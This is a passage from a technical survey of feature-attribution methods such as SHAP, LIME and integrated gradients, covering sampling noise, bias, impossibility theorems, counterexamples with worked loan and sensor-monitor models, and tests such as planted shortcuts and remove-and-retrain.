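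Some researchers have replaced the exact axioms with approximate ones. If every estimate is within $\eta$ of its true score, an unused feature has a score within $\eta$ of zero, and the scores of two interchangeable features differ by at most $2\eta$. *From Points to Coalitions* (2025) uses this kind of bound for scores that measure the value of training data. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2022) found in *Probably Approximate Shapley Fairness with Applications in Machine Learning* that two identical training examples could receive different estimated values, so two people who supplied the same data might receive different payments. Their method takes further samples for whichever score is noisiest relative to its size.

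### How many samples are enough

Mayer and Wüthrich prove that Kernel SHAP's random error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of samples, as Covert and Lee had conjectured. Halving the error therefore takes four times as many samples, and getting one more decimal place right takes a hundred times as many.

More features also require more samples. Li, Yu and Low (2026), in *Adalina*, prove that for an output of limited size, about $n/\epsilon^2$ evaluations suffice to keep the combined error of all $n$ scores below $\epsilon$, apart from a factor that depends on how certain the user wants to be. The combined error is the square root of the sum of the squared errors. For a fixed $\epsilon$, the bound doubles when the number of features doubles. It grows faster if the errors must stay small relative to the scores. If the features share a fixed change in output, the average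 score shrinks as $1/n$. To keep a typical error at a tenth of the average score, $\epsilon$ must shrink as $1/\sqrt n$, and the bound then grows with the square of the number of features.

Several recent estimators are designed to reduce error without more evaluations. One approach changes which coalitions the program draws. *Provably Accurate Shapley Value Estimation via Leverage Score Sampling* (Musco and Witter, 2024) introduced Leverage SHAP, which makes every coalition size equally likely. Its average error was roughly half that of the SHAP library's optimized Kernel SHAP. Its guarantee holds with only slightly more than $n$ evaluations, but it mainly concerns how well the regression fits rather than how accurate each score is.

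The other approach computes exact scores for a simpler approximation of the model, as Thies and colleagues do with trees, and uses sampling only for the difference. Witter and colleagues do this explicitly. *PolySHAP* (2026) adds interaction terms to Kernel SHAP's regression so that it fits the model more closely. Liu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *First-Order Efficiency for Probabilistic Value Estimation via A Statistical Viewpoint*, show that most existing estimators, including Kernel SHAP, use such an approximation implicitly. To first order, the mean squared error is the variance of the weighted difference between the model and its approximation, divided by the number of samples. Their estimator, EASE, uses some of its samples as a pilot to decide which coalitions to draw, then selects the approximation that minimizes this error. It had lower error than the existing estimators they tested.

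Paired sampling evaluates each sampled coalition together with its complement. *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values* (2026) shows that Shapley values depend only on the differences in value between coalitions and their complements, and that pairing makes the regression ignore everything else. In Covert and Lee's tests, pairing reduced the number of samples Kernel SHAP needed by a factor of nine on average. But it isn't always worth the extra evaluations. Mayer and Wüthrich prove that, with large samples, a given number of pairs does at least as well as the same number of single coalitions, but the pairs take twice as many evaluations. For the unbiased estimator, Li and colleagues prove that pairing helps with the same number of evaluations if the values of a coalition and its complement have a positive average product, which is always true of a model whose values are all positive.

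### Run-to-run changes in LIME

LIME also draws its altered inputs at random, and *Green LIME* (2025) calls the resulting instability the most common criticism of the method. A feature can appear to raise the prediction in one run and lower it in the next.

*S-LIME* (2021) measured how much LIME's choice of features varies between runs. It ran LIME 100 times on one breast cancer case, with a forest of 500 trees as the model and 1,000 altered inputs per run, and kept the top five features each time. Only three features appeared consistently, so a doctor who ran LIME once could not have told which two of the five were there by chance. Part of the variation came from the rule that selected the five features, which can pick up spurious ones.

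Larger samples make LIME's explanations more stable. *Are Your Explanations Reliable?* (2023) compared LIME's output for text classifiers at various sample sizes with its output at 5,000 samples. On film reviews, small changes in sample size clearly changed the explanations below about 4,000 samples, and the explanations stabilized above that. *SAM* (2020) found that LIME's heatmaps for images often changed with the random seed, the number that starts the program's sequence of random choices.

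No one has a reliable rule for how many samples LIME needs. *GLIME* (2023) proves that a certain number is enough, but that number grows by a factor of more than 16 with each added feature, so it is far too large to use for a 200-word text. LIME may need far fewer in practice, but it wastes many of its samples. If it switches each feature off with probability one half, nearly every altered copy of a long text lacks about half the words, and the regression gives little weight to copies so far from the original.

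### Errors that more samples do not remove

LIME's scores converge as the number of samples grows, but they may converge to the wrong values. If LIME weighted all altered inputs equally, its scores for the three-condition loan model would approach the Banzhaf values, which total 3/4 instead of 1. The failure of completeness is therefore a *bias*, an error that remains after the sampling noise has averaged out.

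Garreau and von Luxburg calculated these limits for LIME on tabular data. Their first paper, *Explaining the Explainer* (2020), shows that for a linear model the average scores are proportional to the model's slopes, but that one choice of LIME's settings can make an important feature disappear from the explanation. *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (2020) extends the analysis to other models. In the limit, LIME correctly ignores features that a linear model doesn't use. For models that divide the inputs into regions, as decision trees do, it produces misleading artifacts that remain however many samples are drawn.

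*llmSHAP* includes another biased method, designed to reduce the number of model calls. It slides a window along the list of features, computes Shapley values for the features in the window while keeping all the others present, and averages each feature's scores over the windows that contain it. With ten features and a window of three, it needs at most 64 different prompts instead of 1,024.

Naudot and colleagues test it on a game with four features. The coalitions $\{a,b\}$ and $\{b,c\}$ have value 1, all four features together have value 2, and every other coalition has value 0. Features $a$ and $c$ are interchangeable. With a window of two, the first window contains $a$ and $b$ while $c$ and $d$ stay present. Neither $a$ nor $b$ adds value without the other, and together they raise the value from 0 to 2, so each scores 1. In the last window, $c$ lowers the value from 1 to 0 if it joins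 before $d$ and raises it from 0 to 2 if it joins after, so its average contribution in that window is 1/2.

| | $a$ | $b$ | $c$ | $d$ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Window $a,b$ | 1 | 1 | – | – | 2 |
| Window $b,c$ | – | 1 | 1 | – | 2 |
| Window $c,d$ | – | – | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |
| Sliding-window score | 1 | 1 | 3/4 | 1/2 | 3.25 |
| Exact Shapley value | 1/2 | 2/3 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 2 |

The scores sum to 3.25 instead of 2, and $a$ scores higher than $c$ only because of their positions in the list. The paper reports scores of 1/2, 1/2, 1/4 and 0, which result from treating the features outside the window as absent, contrary to its algorithm. Its conclusion is still correct because those scores also violate completeness and symmetry.

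The data that stand in for absent features can cause a similar error. If an interventional method uses the same 100 customers as its background sample throughout, evaluating more coalitions brings the scores closer to the correct values for those 100 customers, but not to the values for the whole customer base.

### The repeated-run test

The simplest way to measure the noise is to compute the same explanation several times and compare the spread of each score with the size of the scores. Each run needs a new random seed and, for a language model, an empty cache. Otherwise the runs may repeat the same random draws, giving a spread of zero.

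Suppose one run with 1,000 coalitions gives income 0.30, debt 0.27 and postcode 0.03, and ten repeats show that each score has a standard deviation of 0.02. Income clearly matters, but the postcode's score is only 1.5 standard deviations from zero, which is weak evidence that the model uses the postcode. The order of income and debt is also in doubt, and the tester can count how often it reverses in the ten runs. Agreement measures based only on rank, such as the one in *BayLIME* (2020), would detect a reversal but miss score changes that leave the order intact.

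Covert and Lee use this comparison as a stopping rule. They continue sampling until the largest standard deviation is below a chosen fraction, such as 1%, of the gap between the highest and lowest scores. Here the ratio is 0.02/0.27, or 7.4%. Because the error shrinks with the square root of the sample size, reaching 1% would take about 55 times as many coalitions, or 55,000. Even that may not be enough to rank two features with nearly equal scores, since the rule compares the error only with the gap between the highest and lowest scores.

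With a language model, the tester can measure the two sources of randomness separately. Repeating the run on the same coalitions with fresh answers measures the noise in the answers. Keeping the stored answers and drawing new coalitions measures the noise from sampling. If the noise in the answers is much larger, the tester should use the available model calls to collect more answers per coalition instead of sampling more coalitions.

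A small spread shows only that the scores are repeatable. The sliding-window method gives $a=1$ and $c=3/4$ on every run of the four-feature game.

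## Methods that satisfy the axioms and still mislead

More samples, a cache or a better path can make a method satisfy its axioms again, but people often want more from the scores than the axioms guarantee. For example, a loan applicant wants to know what to change, and an auditor wants to know whether the model ignores a feature. Even exact scores from a method that satisfies its axioms can mislead both of them.

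### Two loan models with the same score

Suppose a lender's model has one input, annual income in thousands, and outputs the probability of approval. The applicant's income is 60 and the baseline is 20. The table shows three possible models, each linear between the listed incomes.

| Income | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 (baseline) | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 50 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
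| 60 (applicant) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 70 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| **Score for income** | 0.3 | 0.3 | −0.3 |

When a model has a single feature, completeness requires that feature's score to equal the output at 60 minus the output at 20. SHAP, integrated gradients and every other complete method therefore give income a score of 0.3 in both Model A and Model B. Yet a small raise helps the applicant under Model A and hurts them under Model B. Model C behaves exactly like Model A between 50 and 70, but income's score has the opposite sign.

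Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that such pairs exist for any input. In their set-up, a user who sees only the scores must decide which of two behaviours the model shows when one feature moves by at most $\delta$, such as "the output rises" or "the output falls". The theorem covers methods that satisfy completeness and a form of linearity, which requires that when a model is a sum of single-feature functions, each feature gets the score it would get from its own function alone. Integrated gradients and interventional SHAP satisfy both.

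The theorem also assumes that the feature has a continuous range of values around the input, and that the baseline includes values outside the range the user is asking about. The set of possible models must also be rich enough to include functions that follow either candidate behaviour near the input and are piecewise linear elsewhere. ReLU networks meet this condition at moderate sizes, but linear models don't.

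Let $p_0$ be the user's lowest probability of answering correctly across all models with the first behaviour, and $p_1$ the same for the second. The theorem states that

$$p_0 + p_1 \le 1.$$

A user who ignores the scores and flips a coin already reaches a total of 1.

The proof constructs a model with any chosen behaviour near the input and any chosen score. It fixes the behaviour inside the neighbourhood, then tilts the function outside it until the output minus the baseline average equals the chosen score. Linearity extends this to models with many inputs, because the other features can contribute nothing. In the example, suppose a user who sees 0.3 answers "falling" with probability $q$. The user is then right about Model B with probability $q$ and about Model A with probability $1-q$. These probabilities add up to 1. Knowing the input and the baseline doesn't help, because both models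 share them.

This is a worst-case result, so it doesn't show that any particular trained network behaves like Model B. It also doesn't cover features with only two possible values or conditional Shapley values, though Bilodeau and colleagues expect a similar theorem for conditional Shapley values, which would need a different proof. SHAP and integrated gradients satisfy both axioms, and the theorem limits what a user can learn from them. Sarpong and Commey describe it as proof that no method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements at once, which is a different claim.

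*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) gives an impossibility result that does not require a rich set of models. It shows that scores for individual features cannot represent very simple functions with a single group of correlated features, although scores for groups can.

### How often the sign is wrong

Bilodeau and colleagues also consider models too simple for the theorem, of the form $f(x)=ax^n-x$, with $a$ drawn from a standard normal distribution. They find that the score and the slope at $x=1$ have opposite signs for more than a quarter of these models. Suppose $n=2$, $a=1$, and the baseline is 0.8 or −0.8 with equal probability. The average baseline output is 0.64 and the output at 1 is 0, so the score is −0.64, but the slope at 1 is +1.

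The proof assumes that the baseline values average zero, a condition missing from the stated result. This condition matters because with a single baseline value of 0.9 and $n=2$, the signs disagree for fewer than 1% of the models. The score is a much better guide to small changes when the baseline is close to the input, which is consistent with the theorem's requirement that the baseline extend beyond the neighbourhood.

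### Experiments on trained networks

To test whether real networks avoid the worst case, Bilodeau and colleagues trained small ReLU networks on five tabular datasets (wine origin, credit approval, chess outcomes, protein location in *E. coli*, and abalone age). They also trained convolutional networks on three image datasets (MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10). They trained ten networks per dataset from different random seeds and explained 20 test examples on each. The classifiers were between 80% and 100% accurate.

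The researchers asked whether the output was higher on average after an increase in one feature than after a decrease, and whether the output varied more than it did in 80% of comparison cases. They found the correct answers by moving the feature in even steps across a range of ±10% of its full spread and recording the output. A user would answer the first question from the score itself and the second from the size of the score. The researchers tried 40 cut-offs for each question.

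SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every experiment. The plain gradient, SmoothGrad (which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the input) and LIME did much better on some tabular tasks, but every method was close to random guessing on images.

The direction test has a weakness that doesn't affect the theorem. In a linear model, a feature's SHAP score is its slope times its distance from the average, so an applicant with a below-average income gets a negative score for income even if more income always helps. A user who reads a positive score as "increase this" would do about as well as chance, even though dividing the score by the distance from the average gives the exact slope. This may explain why integrated gradients generally did better when the baseline was each feature's minimum instead of its average. No feature is below its minimum, so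 the signs would be right in a linear model.

Bilodeau and colleagues defend their rule by citing papers that use the scores this way, so the experiment tests a common practice. The experiment is weaker evidence that the scores contain no information about direction. The variation test avoids the sign problem, and SHAP and integrated gradients also did poorly on it.

### Asking the model directly

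Bilodeau and colleagues instead recommend defining the question precisely and querying the model for the answer. An applicant who wants to know whether earning 70 rather than 60 would help needs one extra query, which returns 0.6 for Model A and 0.4 for Model B.

Showing that a feature has *no* effect over a range takes more queries, because the output could jump between two of them. A limit on how fast the output can change solves this. Suppose the output can change by at most 1 per unit change in the feature, and an auditor wants to detect any rise of 0.01 as the feature increases by up to 0.05. Queries at increases of 0.015, 0.03 and 0.045 are enough. If the output rises by 0.01 at any point in this range, that point is less than 0.01 from one of the queries, so that query must also show a rise.

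The number of queries needed grows exponentially with the number of features that move together. For ten features, such as ten pixels that might contain a watermark, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that about 20,000 random queries would detect an effect of this size over 90% of the time. That estimate applies to an effect that peaks inside the range. If the output rises only near the corner where all ten features have moved as far as allowed, random sampling would need about 1,000 times as many queries, though an auditor who also queried that corner would find the effect immediately. For most large networks, nobody knows a useful limit on how fast the output can change, so finding no effect is evidence that none exists but doesn't prove it.

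For very small changes, the gradient is enough. It is positive for Model A at 60 and negative for Model B. The gradient works here because it violates completeness and so doesn't depend on the baseline.

### A switch that outranks the sensors

The theorem does not cover features with two values, but Shapley values can mislead there as well. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023) compares Shapley values with a logical definition of relevance. Some sets of features guarantee the prediction when held at their current values, whatever values the other features take. A feature is *relevant* if it belongs to at least one such set from which no feature can be removed without losing the guarantee, and *irrelevant* otherwise.

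One of their functions could describe a monitor for three sensors. The monitor outputs 1, indicating a faulty sensor, if it is switched on and exactly one sensor reads low. Suppose it is on and all three readings are normal, so the output is 0. The normal readings guarantee that output whether the monitor is on or off, so the switch is irrelevant. But if the value function averages over all 16 combinations of switch and sensor states with equal weight, the switch has the largest Shapley value, 0.17, compared with −0.12 for each sensor.

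The null-feature axiom doesn't apply, because the monitor uses the switch. When the readings are unknown, learning that the monitor is on raises the average output from 3/16 to 3/8. The positive score correctly measures that effect, but it misleads someone who wants to know why the monitor reported no fault.

A feature can also affect the output and still score zero. *Towards trustable SHAP scores* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2024) gives an example in which the output is 1 whenever feature 1 is on. When feature 1 is off, the output is 3/2 if feature 2 is on and −1/2 if it is off. With both on, feature 1 scores 0 and feature 2 scores 1/4. Fixing feature 1 as on raises the average output from 3/4 to 1 if feature 2 is unknown, but lowers it from 5/4 to 1 if feature 2 is on, and the two effects cancel. Yet switching feature 1 off would change the output to 3/2, while switching feature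 2 off would change nothing. Banzhaf values give the same scores because the Shapley and Banzhaf formulas are identical for two features.

The null-feature axiom allows this because it requires unused features to score zero but doesn't prevent used features from scoring zero too. This undermines the common reading of a zero score as evidence that a feature has no effect. Bilodeau and colleagues point to a 2021 study by Ruishan Liu and colleagues on eligibility rules for cancer trials, which treated rules with Shapley values near zero as having no effect on patients' relative risk of death.

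*Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) extends the example to continuous features. Near the input (1, 1), the output equals feature 1 and ignores feature 2, but feature 1 gets a score of 0 and feature 2 gets 1/2. The paper also gives a version without jumps that has the same scores, so removing the jumps doesn't prevent the problem.

It is unclear how common such cases are. Huang and Marques-Silva prove that, for any number of features from four upwards, there are functions in which an irrelevant feature has the highest score. However, their lower bounds on the number of affected functions are loose. For five features, they guarantee only that 14 of about 4.3 billion functions have a relevant feature that scores zero.

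### Objections to the examples

One reply is that the examples depend on the value function, and the critics agree. Létoffé and colleagues blame the value function rather than Shapley's formula, and *The Explanation Game* (2025) takes the same view. *Shapley Revisited* (2025) presents averaging over the missing features as a choice about how to turn a classifier into a game. The monitor shows how much this choice matters.

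| Value function | Switch | Each sensor |
|---|---|---|
| Average output, all combinations equally likely | 0.17 | −0.12 |
| Average output, monitor on 99% of the time | 0.003 | −0.125 |
| Single baseline: monitor on, sensor 1 low | 0 | −1 for sensor 1, 0 for the others |
| Share of combinations with the same output | −0.17 | 0.12 |
| 1 if the coalition guarantees the output, otherwise 0 | 0 | 1/3 |

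If the monitor is nearly always on, as one would expect in practice, the ranking is sensible even with the usual value function. sSHAP, a modified SHAP by Létoffé and colleagues, is based on the share of combinations with the same output. On six small decision trees, SHAP ranked an irrelevant feature above a relevant one for 43 of 112 inputs, and sSHAP never did. But for the monitor, sSHAP only reverses the signs, so the switch still ranks first.

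The last value function gives a score of zero to irrelevant features and to no others. But its scores always add up to 1, so they don't show how a premium of 200 arose, and they are harder to compute. The program nuSHAP estimates them by checking each guarantee against a sample of data instead of every possible input. If no other row in the sample has the applicant's exact income, income alone counts as a guarantee.

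Létoffé and colleagues compared the top five features from SHAP and nuSHAP on 11 datasets and reported "essentially no correlation", but their results varied widely by dataset. On a measure where 1 means identical rankings, the average ranged from 0 for handwritten digits to 0.84 for iris flowers. Two random rankings of the four iris features would average a little under 0.5. The comparison also measures how much two definitions of importance disagree, not how accurate either is.

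Another reply is that logical relevance is the wrong standard. Relevance is all or nothing, so a feature that matters in a single improbable combination counts as much as one that usually decides the outcome. For numerical outputs, relevance also depends on how far apart two outputs must be to count as different. The 2024 paper sets this tolerance at 0.5 in the two-feature example. Under its definition, 3/2 counts as the same output as 1, so feature 2 alone also guarantees the output and becomes relevant, which changes the logic-based scores from 1 and 0 to 1/2 each. Any smaller tolerance gives the intended result, but these scores depend on their settings too.

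### Are the axioms too strict?

Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025), in *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, argue that the usual axioms leave too little choice. They show that completeness, linearity and the null-feature axiom force any method's scores for a smooth model into the form

$$\phi(x,f)=\nabla f(x_0)\odot(x-x')+\text{remainder},$$

where $\odot$ multiplies feature by feature and $x_0$ can be any point. For a linear model the remainder is zero, so all such methods agree. For other models they bound the remainder by $L_x dM/2$, where $d$ is the number of features, $M$ is the model's greatest curvature, and $L_x$ limits how much the scores can change when the model's outputs change slightly.

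The bound can be too loose to show that methods agree. For $f=x_1x_2$ with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 1), the Shapley values are 1/2 each and gradient times input gives 1 each. The bound allows a remainder of length 2, but the vector of Shapley values has a length of only 0.71.

Integrated gradients isn't covered at all, because no finite $L_x$ exists for it. Adding

$$0.01\,\sin\bigl(10{,}000\,(x_1-x_2)\bigr)$$

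to that model changes no output by more than 0.01. But along the straight path from (0, 0) to (1, 1), the two gradients change by +100 and −100, and so do the scores. They still add up to 1, as completeness requires. The Shapley values change by at most 0.01. A method can therefore satisfy completeness, linearity and the null-feature axiom and still react violently to a change in the model that is almost invisible in its outputs.

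Taimeskhanov and Garreau keep linearity and drop the other two axioms. They first choose scores for functions that equal 1 inside a box and 0 outside, then build other models from these functions. Each feature's score is a weighted average or weighted difference of the model's outputs, with weights that the user chooses. One choice of weights gives the average output with that feature held at its current value. This score is 0.5 for every one-feature loan model, so it again fails to separate A from B. Giving income 70 a weight of +1 and income 50 a weight of −1 produces scores of 0.2 for Models A and C and −0.2 for Model B. The framework therefore allows direct queries like this one, but users have to know their question before they can choose the weights.

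### Misused scores or inadequate axioms

A defender of the axioms can reply that all these results show only that the scores were misused. No axiom implies that a positive score means "increase this feature" or that a zero means "the model ignores it". Sarpong and Commey argue that scores have meaning only relative to the assumptions behind them, and recommend that researchers report those assumptions.

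The defence is logically correct. The impossibility theorem relies on completeness and linearity, so it can't show that they are false or inconsistent. The score of 0.3 for Models A and B also correctly measures how much higher the applicant's output is than the baseline's.

But reporting the assumptions wouldn't help the applicant, who could know the baseline, the value function and every axiom and still be unable to tell Model A from Model B. The axioms are also partly responsible, because completeness ties the score to the model's output at the baseline, however far the baseline is from the input. This allows the proof to change the score without changing the model's behaviour near the input. The defence therefore preserves the axioms as definitions but gives up much of the reason for treating them as evidence that a method is reliable.

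Completeness is useful when the question is about a comparison with the baseline, as when the insurance customer wants the reasons to add up to the extra premium. If the baseline is the customer's application from last year and only one detail has changed since, that detail's score is the effect of the change. In a model without interactions, each detail's score is the effect of its own change, even if several details have changed.

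When features interact, their Shapley values still add up to the total change in the model's output, but a single value may not match the effect of removing that feature. If a lender accepts either a guarantor or a house as security, an applicant with both gets a Shapley value of 1/2 for each. These add up to 1, the difference between this applicant's approval and the rejection of an applicant with neither. Yet losing only the guarantor would not affect the approval, because the house alone is enough.

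## How to test an explanation method on a model with many features

The tests from the earlier sections can be run without trying every coalition, because the tester either makes a change with a predictable effect on the scores or compares the scores with something easy to measure.

| Test | Property it checks | Access needed | Are queries enough? | What a failure looks like |
|---|---|---|---|---|
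| Model edit | Monotonicity | A wrapper that adds a bonus to the output, or the model itself for subtler edits | Yes, for a bonus | The edit strengthens a feature, but its score falls or stays the same. |
| Merge | Generalized 2-efficiency | Control over which features switch on and off together | Yes | The merged score differs from the sum of the two separate scores. |
| Unused feature | A feature the model ignores scores zero | A wrapper that discards an extra column | Yes | The discarded column gets a nonzero score. |
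| Completeness gap | Completeness | The outputs for the input and the baseline | Yes | The scores do not add up to the difference. |
| Equivalent network | Implementation invariance | The network's layers and weights | No | Two networks with identical outputs get different scores. |
| Weight randomization | Dependence on what the network learned | The network's weights | No | The heatmap barely changes when random numbers replace the weights. |
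| Repeated run | Repeatability | Control over the random seed and any cache | Yes | The scores vary between runs by as much as they differ from one another. |

The fourth column covers only the test, and the scoring method may itself need gradients or weights. A method that only queries the model cannot fail the equivalent-network test if the random seed stays the same, because it gets the same outputs from both networks.

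The tester should first fix the input, the output to explain, the baseline, the list of features and the sample size. The next step is to repeat the run to measure how much the results vary by chance, because most of the other tests compare two numbers. The choice of remaining tests depends on which axioms the user needs. By design, Shapley values fail the merge test and Banzhaf values fail the completeness check, so neither failure indicates a software fault.

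### What a sample can prove

If even one merge fails on exact scores, the method violates 2-efficiency, but a thousand successful merges do not prove that it satisfies the axiom because an untested pair of features might fail.

A random sample of coalitions can miss a feature's effect. If a feature changes the output in 1% of coalitions, the probability that $n$ random coalitions all miss the effect is $0.99^n$, which is 0.37 for 100 coalitions and 0.05 for 300. After 300 draws with no effect, a tester can be 95% confident that the feature changes the output in at most 1% of coalitions, but cannot conclude that it never does.

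Even so, this limit can expose a wrong score. Suppose the tester picks a coalition size at random and then a random coalition of that size, which matches how the Shapley value weights coalitions. If the output lies between 0 and 1, adding a feature can change it by at most 1, so a feature that changes the output in at most 1% of these draws has a Shapley value between −0.01 and 0.01. A reported value of 0.05 for that feature is then probably wrong.

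How a tester draws coalitions also matters. In the lender's rule with 30 conditions, income matters only when the coalition contains all the other features. A tester who draws every coalition with equal probability will almost never draw that one. If the tester first picks the coalition's size at random, it comes up about once in 30 draws, so 100 draws miss it only 3% of the time. But if income mattered only alongside exactly one particular set of 15 features, this method would draw that set about once in 2.3 billion draws.

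Testers cannot prove a violation of the null-feature axiom from a sample of coalitions, because they would have to know that the feature has no effect in *any* coalition. The unused-feature test avoids this problem because the discarded column cannot have an effect.

### Near-null features in a vision-language model

Testers need a tolerance when they check the features a model already has, because almost every input to a neural network changes the output slightly. In *Do VLMs Answer Without Looking?*, Mesa-Cucalon, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran such checks on a vision-language model, which answers questions about images. To detect answers that ignore the image, such as "yellow" for a banana that is visibly another colour, they scored image regions and question words by their Shapley values. Kernel SHAP took 1,500 model runs and 23 seconds per question, so they trained a small network, Seq2SHAP,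 to predict the scores in 0.13 seconds.

The test of both methods used 32 questions with 802 features in total. For each question, it drew 32 coalitions and measured the effect of adding each absent feature. A feature counted as near-null if its largest effect was below 5% of the total change in value, or 10% in a looser version. Two features counted as nearly interchangeable if at least four coalitions allowed a comparison and their effects agreed within the same tolerance on all of those coalitions.

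| Check | Cases at 5% / 10% | Kernel SHAP | Seq2SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness gap, as a share of the total change | – | 0.11 | 0.00000012 |
| Size of near-null features' scores | 5 / 22 features | 0.17 / 0.29 | 0.20 / 0.28 |
| Difference between nearly interchangeable features | 38 / 239 pairs | 0.41 / 0.40 | 0.19 / 0.24 |

The figures are averages, and the last two rows are in standard deviations of the scores for the same question. For comparison, two independent scores from a normal distribution would differ by 1.13 standard deviations on average.

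Seq2SHAP's tiny completeness gap is not evidence of accuracy, because its last step shifts every score by the same amount until the total is right. A list of random numbers would pass after the same step. Kernel SHAP's gap is more surprising, because its regression also forces the scores to add up to the total. The gap probably arose because Mesa-Cucalon and colleagues measured the total again for the test and got a number that differed by 11% on average and 51% in the worst case. They attribute Kernel SHAP's gaps to measurement noise from several sources, including the small number of coalitions, but the completeness check uses no sampled coalitions.

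Seq2SHAP and Kernel SHAP perform about equally on near-null features. Seq2SHAP does better on interchangeable pairs, even though it was trained to predict Kernel SHAP estimates, perhaps because training averaged out some of the sampling noise in those estimates.

The 5% tolerance for near-null features is loose. With about 25 features per question, the average score is only 4% of the total change, so a feature could pass as near-null with an above-average score. Each feature was absent from only about half of the 32 coalitions, so it was checked about 16 times. A feature with a large effect in 10% of coalitions would pass all 16 checks with probability 0.19. The results therefore suggest that Seq2SHAP respects these axioms about as well as Kernel SHAP does, but not that either satisfies them. The researchers call the tests approximate, and they did not test linearity, which would have required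 training separate estimators.

### Planting the answer

No axiom guarantees that an explanation method will find the few telltale words a developer suspects a model relies on. In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) tested whether methods find such words. They inserted invented tokens, which did not occur in the original texts, into copies of real texts such as film reviews, and let the tokens alone determine the label. These copies enlarged the training data by 20%.

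They then confirmed that the models used the shortcut. On new texts that all contained it, models trained with the shortcut were at least 99.7% accurate, while models trained on the original data scored 50%, no better than guessing. A good method should therefore rank the planted tokens first. In harder versions, a token affected the label only if a second one was also present, or the order of two tokens determined the label.

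The table shows the share of top-ranked tokens that belonged to the shortcut in short reviews of films. The researchers tested BERT and an LSTM, an older type of language network. Since a token's gradient is a list of numbers, they had to reduce it to a single number, such as its mean or its length as a vector.

| Method | LSTM, one token | LSTM, ordered pair | BERT, one token | BERT, ordered pair |
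|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, length | 0.95 | 0.51 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Gradient, mean | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.41 | 0.42 |
| Gradient times input | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.29 | 0.31 |
| Integrated gradients, zero baseline | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.29 | 0.31 |
| Integrated gradients, placeholder-token baseline | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| LIME, 3,000 altered texts | 1.00 | 0.85 | 0.98 | 0.77 |

The best method for BERT was the length of the gradient, which violates both completeness and sensitivity. Integrated gradients satisfies both in theory, but with a zero baseline its results matched those of gradient times input to two decimals in all nine BERT tests. This may be because BERT rescales each token's numbers to a standard size. Shrinking them towards zero would then barely change the output until they were almost zero, so even 1,000 evenly spaced points along the path could miss most of the change. A completeness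 check would show whether this had happened.

The planted-shortcut test checks only which tokens score highest, so a method can pass even if the sizes of its scores are wrong. Bastings and colleagues also used one training run per model and only English texts with two possible labels. A method that finds an easy shortcut may miss a harder one. On the LSTM, gradient times input found every single-token shortcut, but its precision fell to 0.35 on long reviews when the label depended on a token and its context. Developers should therefore plant a shortcut that resembles the one they suspect.

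When testing with synthetic data, it is possible to confuse the features that carry information about the label with the features the model uses. In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) generated 16 features, of which only four depended on the quantity that set the label. They treated ranking the other 12 first as the worst possible result. But all 16 features contain the same noise term, and a linear model can use the 12 to cancel it. For example, let $x_1=z+\eta$ and $x_2=\eta$, where $z$ determines the label and $\eta$ is noise. The model $x_1-x_2$ recovers $z$ exactly. Although $x_2$ alone carries no information about $z$, the model depends on it, so a nonzero score for $x_2$ is correct.

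### Removing features and retraining

Hooker and colleagues built that dataset to validate *remove-and-retrain*, or ROAR. A common way to test a heatmap is to delete the pixels it ranks highest and see how far the network's accuracy falls. But the damaged images look unlike anything in the training data, which alone may lower accuracy. ROAR replaces the top-ranked pixels in every training and test image with an average colour, then trains new networks from scratch.

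On ImageNet, replacing a random 90% of the pixels in each image reduced a network's accuracy from 76.68% to 0.5%, but networks retrained on images altered in the same way reached 63.53%. Most of the drop therefore came from the unfamiliar images rather than from lost information. Under ROAR, the gradient, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation did no better than a random choice of pixels on any of three datasets. Two methods that combine the gradients from several noisy copies of an image, by averaging their squares or taking their variance, did far better.

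The heatmap explains the original network, but ROAR measures the accuracy of a retrained one. If the original network uses only one of two identical pixels, a correct heatmap highlights that pixel. After it is removed, the retrained network can learn to use the other pixel, so accuracy stays the same and ROAR gives the correct heatmap a bad result. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge both problems and recommend repeating the test with different shares of the pixels removed, because a sudden drop in accuracy can reveal redundant features.

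ROAR also gives some heatmaps better scores because of their shape. In *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, Song, Cha and Seo (2023) removed random parts of bird photographs and measured accuracy after retraining.

| Share of image removed | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scattered pixels | 76% | 73% | 71% | 68% | 62% |
| One rectangle | 66% | 44% | 28% | 17% | 5% |

Removing scattered pixels leaves neighbours that carry much the same information, but removing a rectangle can erase the whole bird. Blurring a heatmap makes its top-ranked pixels clump together, and it improved the ROAR result in 76 of 81 comparisons. Blurring uses only the heatmap, so it cannot add information about the network. It may average out noise, so the improvement could sometimes be deserved, but Song and colleagues are right that a better ROAR result does not prove that a heatmap reveals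 more about the model. The two best methods in Hooker and colleagues' study tended to remove whole objects, so the shape of the removed regions may explain part of their success.

ROAR is therefore better at finding which parts of the images carry information about the label than at checking an explanation of one trained network. It also takes a lot of compute. Hooker and colleagues trained five networks for each combination of method, dataset and share of pixels removed.

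### Infidelity depends on the question

Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, proposed a test that needs no retraining. It uses the scores to predict how the output will change when the input changes, and takes the mean squared error of the predictions:

$$\mathrm{INFD}=\mathbb{E}_{I}\Bigl[\bigl(I^\top\phi-[f(x)-f(x-I)]\bigr)^2\Bigr].$$

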